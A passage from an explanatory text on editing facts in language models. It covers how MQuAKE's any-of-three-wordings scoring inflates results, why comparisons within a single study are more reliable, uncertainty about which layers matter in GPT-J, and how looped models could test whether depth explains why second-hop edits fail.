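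Scoring rules add to the problem. MQuAKE counts a question as correct if the model answers any of three wordings correctly, so a model with a 10 per cent chance on each would score 27 per cent if the chances were independent. A study that uses one wording can therefore report a much lower score for the same ability. Many papers also measure direct success by whether the new object is more probable than the old one, which is an easier test than whether the model generates the new object.

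For these reasons, the most reliable evidence comes from comparisons within a single study, where the model, prompts and scoring stay the same. In several models, such comparisons show both the difference between first-hop and second-hop edits and the opposite effect of moving an edit deeper. The exact layers are much less certain, because most of them come from GPT-J, a model from 2021, and *Does Localization Inform Editing?* warns that its findings may not extend to larger models.

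Newer architectures could test the layer explanation better than larger versions of these experiments would. A looped model runs the same layers repeatedly, so a single edit is available both before and after the model identifies the bridge entity. If depth is the main obstacle, second-hop edits should fail much less often in a looped model than in an ordinary model of similar ability. If they fail just as often, the mismatch between a name and a description would be the more likely cause.
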